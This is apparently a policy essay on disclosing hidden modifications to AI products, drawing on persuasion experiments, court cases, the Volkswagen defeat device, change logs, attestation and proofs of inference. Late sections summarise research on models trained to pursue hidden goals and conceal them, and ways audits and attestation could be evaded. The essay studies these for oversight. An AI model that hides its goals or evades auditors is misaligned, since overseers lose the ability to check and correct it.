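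The largest study is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They instructed 19 models to argue for set positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. Participants' views shifted by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would reach 15.9. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

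Hackenburg and colleagues also compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which they describe as equal in size and different only in their post-training. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Both were called GPT-4o, so a user would have had no reason to treat the later version with more caution.

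A hidden bias can also sway people on questions that aren't political. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an algorithm with a bias they had not been told about. When the algorithm disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time.

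The evidence is weaker for the fear that an assistant could tailor its arguments to each person. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents details such as the participant's age and politics. The odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with these details than against a human without them. The researchers also reported that the details made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive than it was without them, but withdrew that claim in their *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The corrected difference could be due to chance (P = 0.07).

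With a far larger sample, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added only 0.43 of a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

These results count against one version of the political argument, but Forethought's version does not depend on tailored arguments. A company could target a district by giving the same slanted answer only to voters there, and people elsewhere would not see that answer or have reason to complain.

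### Whether telling people reduces the effect

Disclosure meant to protect users should make them harder to sway, but general warnings mostly don't. Naaman told Scientific American, in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, that his team warned some participants beforehand that the AI would be biased and told others afterwards that it had been, but "nothing helped." In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, the 54% of people with a biased chatbot who recognised the bias were swayed about as much as those who did not. That comparison is less reliable because the sample was small and the researchers could not randomly assign who would notice.

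In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about flattery. Their 2,610 participants talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some participants saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." They trusted it slightly less than participants without a banner did (*d* between 0.11 and 0.18), but they were about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

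Rauchfleisch and Jungherr got a much better result by showing people the instructions themselves. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies and had orders not to reveal this goal. The researchers divided them into three groups:

- People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale.
- People who saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated moved 13.1 points, which is practically the same. Nearly everyone in all three groups already knew they were talking to an AI.
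- People who saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its goal, moved 6.3 points.

The notice therefore halved the effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison found a smaller reduction with a different kind of warning. They had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception each of them held, such as one about rent control or trade deficits. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that the model's training data favoured the party they opposed, shown next to a photograph of Altman with one of that party's politicians. These participants changed their minds 28% less than people who saw no warning. A message that mentioned bias without giving its direction had significantly less effect than the partisan warnings.

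In this case the warning did some harm. The chatbot was explaining the consensus among economists, and people who had read the warning kept more of their misconceptions. A notice can make users distrust a good answer as well as a bad one. If a company had to announce every modification, including those that make answers more accurate, users could benefit less from the more accurate answers.

The notices that worked best told people which way the system would push them, but the banner about flattery did too, so this can't be the whole explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the banner did not reduce that feeling. People may also accept that a general warning applies to others but doubt that it applies to them.

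These experiments provide stronger support for a specific notice at the moment of use than for a public document. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants saw the instructions just before the conversation, on the same screen. None of the experiments tested a system spec on a company's website, which most users would never open. The case for such a document depends more on journalists, researchers and rival companies reading it, and on its effect on the people who write the instructions. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. A company that expects this reaction has a reason not to write instructions it would be embarrassed to publish, which benefits even shoppers who never read the document.

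### From the laboratory to ordinary use

An obvious objection is that people in experiments don't use AI as they normally would. Researchers pay them to take part, the sessions are short, and the slant is often extreme. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong slant to see what was possible. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would put up with long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey, which they call perhaps the most important limit on their findings.

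That limit matters less for writing assistants than for chatbots designed to argue, because people open an assistant to write an email or an essay and meet the slant along the way. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft and refine text. Even in the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, participants needed only two turns to earn the fee but averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

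Small effects could still matter in a close vote. Naaman told Science News that to flip an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania." If an assistant had two million users among the state's voters, it would have to change the vote of one in a hundred. This calculation is hypothetical, because the experiments measured opinions on a scale or an imaginary budget, not votes. Outside the laboratory, people also hear from friends, newspapers and rival assistants, whose slants may cancel out. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (2026) treats the political experiments as proof that chatbots can move people's judgement, but warns against assuming that the effect would be the same size in health.

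None of these studies measured how a hidden change in a commercial product affected its users. Outside researchers would find that hard to measure because they would need to know when the company made the change and which users it applied to. Secrecy therefore also makes it harder to gather the evidence that could answer the objection. That is a reason to want disclosure, but it does not show that the effects in ordinary use are large.

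The arguments based on reliance and consent do not depend on how many opinions shift. An engineer who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may lose work because of it, even if none of his opinions change.

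## The case for leaving disclosure to developers

If Anthropic notified that engineer that it had weakened his answer, a rival laboratory would learn the same thing from such a notice. Anthropic gave this as its reason for hiding the Fable 5 restriction when it announced that it would make the restriction visible. This is still the best argument for letting developers decide what to disclose.

### A narrow secret or a broad notice

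Mowshowitz compares a visible safeguard to an oracle, because evaders can learn from its notices roughly where the boundary lies. Anthropic warned in June that the developer then has to widen the safeguard, and that most of the extra requests it catches come from innocent people. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also said it was mainly worried about foreign adversaries, on whom terms of service and account bans have almost no effect.

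Out of a million requests to Fable 5, the invisible safeguard would affect 300, going by Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%. Mowshowitz considers a hypothetical visible safeguard that triggers ten times as often, which would affect 3,000. Anthropic did not publish how many of the 300 would be mistakes, so suppose that 200 came from people building a rival frontier model and 100 did not. If the visible safeguard catches the same 200, its mistakes rise from 100 to 2,800, or from a third of the requests affected to about 93%.

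Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but still thinks secrecy was the worse choice, because it also affects people whom the safeguard never touches. He supposes that users worry about secret interference in 3% of requests, or 30,000 in a million. The visible safeguard would divert only 2,700 more requests per million than the hidden one. If a silent weakening harms a user about as much as a visible fallback, secrecy does more harm overall when worrying about a request does more than 9% as much harm as a fallback. That threshold is low, because a user who gets a fallback still has an answer from Opus 4.8 and knows where it came from, whereas a worried user may redo the work or take it to another company.

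The 3% and the factor of ten are both hypothetical, but people did worry. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he could not trust the best model in the world in his own field, building models. Some AI safety researchers hesitated to use Fable at all.

Mowshowitz's reply has a gap. Users were suspicious because Anthropic had announced the restriction, so a cynical developer might conclude that it should hide the restriction's existence as well. That would avoid suspicion until an employee, a lawsuit or an outside test revealed the restriction, and then users would have reason to doubt every earlier answer. Mowshowitz also points out that all AI companies already inhibit some answers in ways users can't see, often through training, and sometimes without knowing exactly what they have inhibited. In his view, the critics are arguing about how much of this is acceptable.

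### How often visible safeguards misfire

Anthropic's experience with its visible safeguards gives some idea of the drawback. In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reports fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes requests the classifiers were right to stop, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.03% for the hidden restriction, since one session can contain many requests.

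Biology was the worst case. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because finishing a better classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The 85% cut in August came after Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. The safeguard was visible throughout, so most of its original breadth must have come from the unfinished classifier, not from the need to withstand probing. Anthropic still blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. Visibility may explain some of that margin, but the company doesn't say how much.

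Fallbacks can also make the model look much worse in tests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the safeguards interfered, which moved it from 2nd place to 94th. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, compared with 17.6% of those diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined score was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. The testers could separate the two groups only because the fallback was visible. If it had been hidden, they would have seen a lower score without knowing why.

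A safeguard can be visible and still be hard to beat. Anthropic's outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that removes all the safeguards, although the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A company that can detect people probing its safeguards has less need to hide those safeguards. However, keeping the traffic reduces privacy, because business customers can no longer have their data deleted immediately.

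### Trade secrets and confidential prompts

A company may also want to protect work that its competitors could copy. A good system prompt can take months of testing, and a steering vector or a classifier's training data can take longer. The main legal test of this argument in AI so far concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of this data, covering 12 topics such as its sources, its size and whether it includes copyrighted material. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

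In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had described its own too vaguely. The company had not claimed that its data was unique or that it cleaned the data in a distinctive way. The day after it sued, it had also published a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. This suggests that a company can describe what it does in general terms and keep the valuable details secret. A developer that objects to disclosing a modification would likewise have to explain which fact is valuable and why a general description would reveal it.

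Deployers also have reasons to keep their instructions private. A shop's system prompt might contain the lowest price its assistant may accept, or its rules for spotting false refund claims. Publishing the refund rules would help people make false claims at honest customers' expense.

The two largest developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have already written rules on what their models may conceal about their instructions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets deployers keep their system prompts confidential. Claude may refuse to reveal a prompt's contents, but it may not deny having one, even if the deployer tells it to. It can also play a character with another name and decline to confirm whose model it is, as long as it doesn't deny being Claude. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec took much the same approach, under which a model should withhold confidential instructions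 without pretending that they don't exist. Both companies earn money from deployers and have good reason to protect their secrets, yet neither thought that this required lying about whether a prompt exists.

These rules don't help the shopper much, because they apply only when a user asks, and she has no reason to. If she did ask, she would learn only that the assistant has a system prompt, which is true of almost every AI product. She needs to know that the assistant favours certain brands. The shop could tell her that in one sentence without publishing the prompt, its prices or its refund rules.

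The shop may reply that its deal with Alder is confidential. But she needs to know about the deal to judge the advice, so confidentiality doesn't settle whose interest should come first. A secret recipe is different, because a diner can judge the meal without it.

### Compelled speech

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. A disclosure law can therefore fail in court even if it is good policy. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply:

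- Under *Zauderer*, the most lenient, the government can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements that reasonably relate to a substantial interest and don't burden the company unduly. Most laws pass.
- Under *Central Hudson*, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Laws can pass, but judges look harder at the details.
- Under strict scrutiny, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely pass.

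The first two apply only to commercial speech, roughly speech connected to a sale. *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, concerned an Ohio lawyer whose newspaper advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The state wanted him to add that they might still owe costs. The Court upheld the requirement because it covered only "factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of his services, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Assessing Commercial Disclosure*. Judges still disagree about whether the lenient test extends beyond correcting misleading advertisements.

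Companies that oppose disclosure rules can point to *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A state law, AB 587, made large social media companies report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about each. Violations carried fines of up to $15,000 each per day. The court held that these reports were not commercial speech and that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny. Law professor Eric Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) quotes the court's objection that the law forced every company to reveal its "policy opinion about contentious issues." The court did not decide whether California could require companies simply to publish their terms of service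 and explain how they enforce them.

The xAI case raises the same question for AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of Bernal's order. He found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it helps people choose between models. xAI had argued that California was really trying to influence its models' opinions, but Bernal found nothing in the law's text to support that. He was inclined to think that the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the case had so little to do with misleading advertisements. He wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning, but had not shown that it was likely to.

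xAI appealed. California replied that the law covers "classic commercial speech," according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which exists to defend free speech, also filed a brief in favour of more transparency, as it explains in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law remains in force in the meantime. Lawyers quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could undo other AI transparency laws as well.

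A climate case that the same court decided on 9 November hints at where the line might fall. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that California can, for now, make large companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But the court found that two other requirements probably violate the First Amendment. One would have made companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions. The other would have made them assess the risks climate change poses to their business, which the court considered a matter of prediction and value judgement on a politically contested subject.

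If judges treat AI in the same way, a rule requiring a shop to disclose that its assistant promotes partner brands would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge. The statement is factual, concerns the shop's own conduct and bears directly on a purchase. A rule requiring a developer to assess whether its model is politically biased would be much more vulnerable, since people disagree about what counts as bias. A rule requiring the developer to report what its customers put in their prompts might also be vulnerable, because that information concerns someone else's conduct. The system specification that Burtell and Mahmood propose falls in between. A list of post-training modifications is mostly factual, but a requirement to state "intended values" could be challenged if the government prescribed the categories.

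The constitutional argument therefore affects how a legislature should write a disclosure duty more than whether it can impose one. The Ninth Circuit could still change that, and the argument doesn't limit lawmakers outside the United States.

### Notices that nobody reads

Even a lawful notice may do no good. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure is among the most common and least successful forms of regulation. People mostly don't read the notices, and those who do often can't understand them or use them to make a better decision. Each new notice can also seem reasonable to lawmakers because it takes only a minute to read, but reading every notice would leave a person little time for anything else.

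Later research mostly supports them. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visits to the websites of 90 software sellers. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those left too soon to have read much of it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Its terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% did not notice.

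Shorter notices may not be enough either. Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested simplified privacy notices in 2016, including one designed like a warning label, and found that they had little or no effect on what people understood or how much they were willing to reveal.

This evidence counts heavily against a rule that makes users click through a page about system prompts and classifiers, but less against a brief notice that appears when a modification affects an answer. Showing people the chatbot's instructions on the same screen halved its influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, though people who saw such a notice every day might soon ignore it.

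It also has little bearing on documents meant for specialists. Probably very few of Fable 5's users read its system card, but enough people did that Anthropic reversed the policy. Bakos and his colleagues had doubted that a few careful readers could discipline software sellers, because they found so few such readers. Frontier models are unusual in that bloggers and journalists study each release, and a kettle shop's AI assistant will not get the same attention.

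### Changes made every day

Companies can change prompts and classifiers quickly, so reporting every change could become expensive. Suppose a company has 20 AI products and changes each of them twice a week, for a total of about 2,080 changes a year. If each disclosure takes an hour to write and check, the work would fill roughly one full-time job. A large developer would hardly notice that expense, but a small deployer could not afford it. Users would also receive 40 notices a week, mostly about changes that don't matter to them.

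A rule that required developers to file notice before changing a deployed model could delay urgent repairs, such as the system prompt update that improved Fable 5's handling of conversations about self-harm.

A company could instead report changes afterwards, in batches, and leave out the trivial ones. Reporting this way need not be difficult, although deciding which changes are trivial is. AB 587 required companies to describe changes to their terms of service twice a year, and the Ninth Circuit left open whether that part of the law was valid. Software teams usually keep a dated record of their edits anyway. Anthropic's change log for the Fable 5 system card even lists the removal of the word "further."

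Frequent changes are also a reason to want a record. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by seconds0, tested how often the model's classifier blocked harmless academic questions, and warned that the results were a snapshot because Anthropic could retune the classifier without changing the model. The more often a company makes such adjustments, the sooner an outside test goes out of date, and without a log nobody outside the company can tell when to repeat it.

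### Whether publishing prompts has done harm

Anthropic publishes the core system prompts of its Claude apps, and xAI publishes system prompts for Grok on the code-sharing site GitHub. If disclosure were as harmful as the preceding arguments imply, both companies should have suffered for it. Neither has publicly blamed it for lost business or a security failure, though no study seems to have measured the effect. Both have kept publishing, which suggests that they find any harm tolerable. xAI did so while telling a court that summaries of its training data would reveal its secrets, so it presumably considers its prompts less valuable than its data.

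This is weak evidence that publication is harmless. A competitor that copied a useful instruction would leave little trace, and the companies choose what to publish. Anthropic, for example, leaves out the rules its classifiers follow. The published prompts are also for general-purpose assistants, and such prompts rarely contain supplier terms or fraud rules. The experience does count against the claim that publishing any system prompt gives away a company's most valuable work.

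### What each argument justifies withholding

The precision argument supports keeping a safeguard's trigger secret. A developer should not have to publish the exact boundary, and for a few safeguards it may be right not to notify users each time the safeguard acts. The argument is a much weaker reason to hide that a safeguard exists. Anthropic announced its June restriction to everyone, including the people it wanted to stop, and still expected it to work. A developer could also delay the notice, for instance by telling a customer at the end of the month that a safeguard had affected some of their requests. Evaders would learn less from a delayed notice, but it would come too late for an engineer who had already dropped a good design.

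Trade secrecy protects the content of a modification, such as the wording of a prompt or the numbers in a steering vector. It covers the modification's existence only when that fact is itself the secret, as with an instruction about an unreleased product. The First Amendment doesn't give companies a general right to conceal any of this, but it may protect them from having to judge their own models in the government's terms. Unread notices and the burden of frequent reports are reasons to send users fewer notices, but they don't justify keeping a change out of a public log, which users can ignore.

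The hardest case is a safeguard that works only as long as nobody suspects it. Disclosing it would make it ineffective, but if the developer keeps it secret, the public cannot check whether the secrecy was necessary.

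## The case for telling regulators and auditors in confidence

A developer can't publicly defend a safeguard that works only while nobody suspects it, but could defend it to an auditor who has agreed to keep it secret. Under this middle position, the public would normally learn what kinds of modification a company makes, such as weakening some answers about AI research. A regulator, or an auditor it has accredited, would see the prompts, the steering vectors and the rules that trigger them. In the rare case where a safeguard's very existence must stay secret, only the auditor would know about it.

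Camargo proposes a technical version, in which companies commit to an exact record of their serving stack and authorised auditors check it without the contents becoming public. Casper, Ezell and colleagues had already argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outsiders can't audit a model properly just by sending it requests. They wanted auditors to have access to the model's internals and to company documents, with technical, physical and legal protections against leaks.

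Confidential disclosure would keep the exact boundary of a safeguard, the wording of an expensive prompt and a shop's refund rules secret from the public, but the company would no longer be the only judge of what has to stay secret. In the kettle example, the shopper would learn that the assistant promotes partner brands. The auditor would read the Alder instruction and could check that it doesn't also require the assistant to invent faults in Birch.

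### What carmakers have to file

US vehicle emissions rules offer a precedent. *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution*, in the eCFR, the government's online text of its regulations, defines an auxiliary emission control device (AECD) as any part of a vehicle's design that senses temperature, speed, gear or "any other parameter" and uses it to switch, delay or adjust the equipment that cleans the exhaust. The definition covers software, so an AECD can be a few lines of code, much like a classifier that switches on a steering vector.

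Many AECDs are legitimate. An AECD is an illegal "defeat device" if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet, unless the official tests already substantially include those conditions, or the device is needed to protect the vehicle from damage or accident, does no more than starting the engine requires, or keeps an emergency vehicle running.

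A carmaker has to explain its AECDs when it applies for permission to sell a model. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required a list of every AECD, with the parameters it senses and controls and a justification for each. For any AECD that reduced the effectiveness of the emission controls, the carmaker had to give a detailed justification and explain why it was not a defeat device. Carmakers generally claim the technical details as confidential business information, which lets the regulator see them without revealing them to competitors. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigates a design, the carmaker has to convince the agency that the design doesn't unnecessarily weaken the controls, according to a copy of the rule from J. J. Keller Compliance Network.

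The same form would have suited Fable 5's original restriction fairly well:

| What a carmaker files | What Anthropic could have filed in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| What the device senses | Whether a request concerns frontier model development, with the classifier's rules and threshold |
| What it controls | The prompt, activations or added weights, with the actual text and vectors |
| Why it reduces effectiveness | The risk of speeding up developers with weaker safeguards |
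| Why it is not a defeat device | No direct equivalent, because there is no agreed definition of an improper weakening |

Anthropic put a general version of the first three answers in its system card. A confidential filing could have added the classifier's rules and a measurement of how much worse the model's answers became, neither of which anyone outside the company had.

The missing definition is a bigger problem. Emissions rules set a limit in grams per mile, so an engineer can measure whether a device makes a car exceed it. An AI authority would have no comparable number for judging whether an answer about kettles or chip design is good. System prompts also change far more often than car designs do.

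### How Volkswagen hid its software

Volkswagen left its defeat device out of its applications. At the time, most official emissions tests took place in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that tracked the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When the readings matched a test, the emission controls worked fully. On the road, the software switched to other settings, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, as the EPA set out in its notice of violation in September 2015.

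The discovery began with people who had no access to the filings. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary driving. They fitted three cars with portable equipment and drove them around California. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta had exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by 15 to 35 times and a Volkswagen Passat by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW had mostly stayed within it.

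California's regulator and the EPA then investigated. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but further tests showed little improvement. The company admitted to the device in September 2015, after the regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

The filing duty therefore did not reveal the device, but it gave regulators grounds to act. Leaving an AECD off the list was itself a violation, and regulators could refuse permission to sell new cars. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties. The EPA had also told carmakers in September 2015 that it would start testing cars in ways they could not predict.

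An AI authority could do something similar by sending requests from ordinary accounts that the company can't identify. But the West Virginia engineers had the car and a legal limit to compare its exhaust with. An AI tester has only the answers, and Camargo proves that answers alone can't reveal which part of the stack produced a behaviour, so an authority also needs evidence from inside the company to check a filing.

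### A change log that developers can't quietly rewrite

One kind of evidence is a log built with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same one. A developer can therefore publish the fingerprint of a prompt without revealing the prompt, and can't later pretend that the prompt was different. The process could work like this:

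1. Before a new prompt, steering vector or filter goes live, the developer computes its fingerprint. It first adds a random string to the file, because an outsider could otherwise guess a short instruction such as "recommend Alder first" and check the guess against the published fingerprint.
2. The developer signs the fingerprint, dates it and adds it to a public log. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so removing or altering an old entry would break the chain.
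3. The servers record which versions were active for each request.
4. An auditor later asks for the files, recomputes their fingerprints and compares them with the log and the servers' records.
5. The auditor reads the files and judges whether they fit what the company has told the public.

Camargo writes the signed record as

R = Sign(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

where H is the hash function, θ is the model's weights, I is the set of rules that modify its behaviour, S is the sampling settings, C is the serving code and t is the time. He would also have companies fingerprint the system prompt. If a developer added an election steering vector after an outside test, the fingerprint of I would change. The public would learn that the test might be out of date, and the auditor could find out why.

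An auditor can't tell from a log alone whether it is complete. If the developer runs a steering vector and never logs it, every fingerprint still matches, just as Volkswagen's list of auxiliary emission control devices contained no obvious gap. A log can also miss changes in the data that a logged rule uses. Suppose a shop logs the rule "add the sponsor's text to the question" but fetches that text from a database for each request. The rule's fingerprint stays the same whether the text praises Alder or attacks Birch, so the log has to cover the database too.

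### Attestation and its weak points

Hardware attestation could close part of this gap. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and a secret signing key from the manufacturer. When the serving software starts, the processor computes and signs fingerprints of the loaded code and settings. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprints with the log. An unlogged steering vector in the loaded settings would produce a mismatch.

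This works only for requests that reach the attested machine. A company could keep one set of machines for inspection and answer some customers from another, unless each user's connection were tied to an attestation. The auditor also has to trust the processor's manufacturer and the physical security of the hardware. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from such systems. The attacker needed physical access to the machine, which an AI company that runs its own data centre already has.

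Even perfect attestation would only confirm that a declared rule ran. As Camargo points out, it can't establish that the rule is politically neutral, commercially fair or legal.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

For a proof of inference, the company first publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint of a model's weights. For each answer, it can then prove mathematically that the answer came from those weights, without revealing them or relying on a trusted processor.

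Checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it. Suppose a company claims to have multiplied two tables, A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns, to get a table C. Repeating this by the usual method takes about 69 billion multiplications. The checker can instead choose a random list of numbers r, compute A(Br) and compare it with Cr. This takes about 50 million multiplications, and if C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Modern proof systems use more elaborate random checks, which also let the company keep the tables secret.

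In November 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators released a prototype, FlashProve. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), it could reveal when a routing service secretly substitutes another model or an attacker tampers with the answer. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and that an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests.

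Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested, so no company is likely to prove every answer at present.

An auditor could instead demand proofs for a random sample of requests after the model has answered them. Proving one request in a thousand would add about 7% to the computing bill. Fable 5's original restriction would have affected about 300 requests in a million. At that sampling rate, an auditor would have about a 26% chance of picking at least one affected request from a million requests, and about a 95% chance from ten million. If the company had altered the model's activations and committed only to the original weights, it could not produce a valid proof for that request. The sample would probably miss a modification aimed at one person.

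A proof of this kind covers only the model's calculation. It can't rule out that the company trained a preference for Alder into the weights it committed to. It also can't show that the shopper's question was the only text entering the model, unless the company must also commit to the system prompt and anything else it adds. Anthropic acknowledges that the published paper, the formally verified protocol and the prototype's running code might not match. Pogorelec notes that people still have to check the formal statements by hand, and that the software that produces the proofs has not been formally verified.

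### What auditors can find with inside access

An auditor who has a system prompt can easily read it, but working out what a fine-tune does is much harder because the change consists of millions of numbers. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could do it.

The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue the hidden goal of pleasing reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of these programs, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggested that it had learned the general goal and not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the goal when asked.

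Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. They used methods such as searching the data and breaking the model's activations into features that people can interpret. The fourth team could only send requests and read the answers, and did not find the goal.

Four teams and one model are not much evidence, and the result may depend more on access to the training data, which included the invented documents, than on access to the weights. Unlike an auditor on a routine visit, the teams also knew there was something to find. A dishonest developer could also withhold the revealing files. Still, the experiment suggests that an authority should be entitled to training data as well as the finished model.

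A larger set of tests, *AuditBench* (2026), makes inside access look less decisive. It contains 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, including secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. The researchers trained the models to conceal these behaviours, partly by rewriting answers that gave them away. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools, and did best with tools that generated varied questions for the model. Those tools need no inside access. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped the agent, but some that worked well on their own did not.

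The agent also found behaviours more easily when the model had learned them from documents, as in the experiment by Marks and colleagues, than when it had learned them from example conversations. A shop that wanted its assistant to favour Alder would probably train it on example conversations, so the three successful teams may have had an easier task than a real auditor would.

### METR's access to Anthropic

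Confidential access already exists on a voluntary basis. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work at about two and a half full-time people for just over eleven weeks, with about fifteen staff interviews and access to internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. This is the kind of inspection that the middle position requires, although the study was not about hidden modifications.

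METR could compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." One of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded much more certain than the private one, and an outsider could not have known that. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

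Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's reports, but METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used that right to disclose that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers." METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

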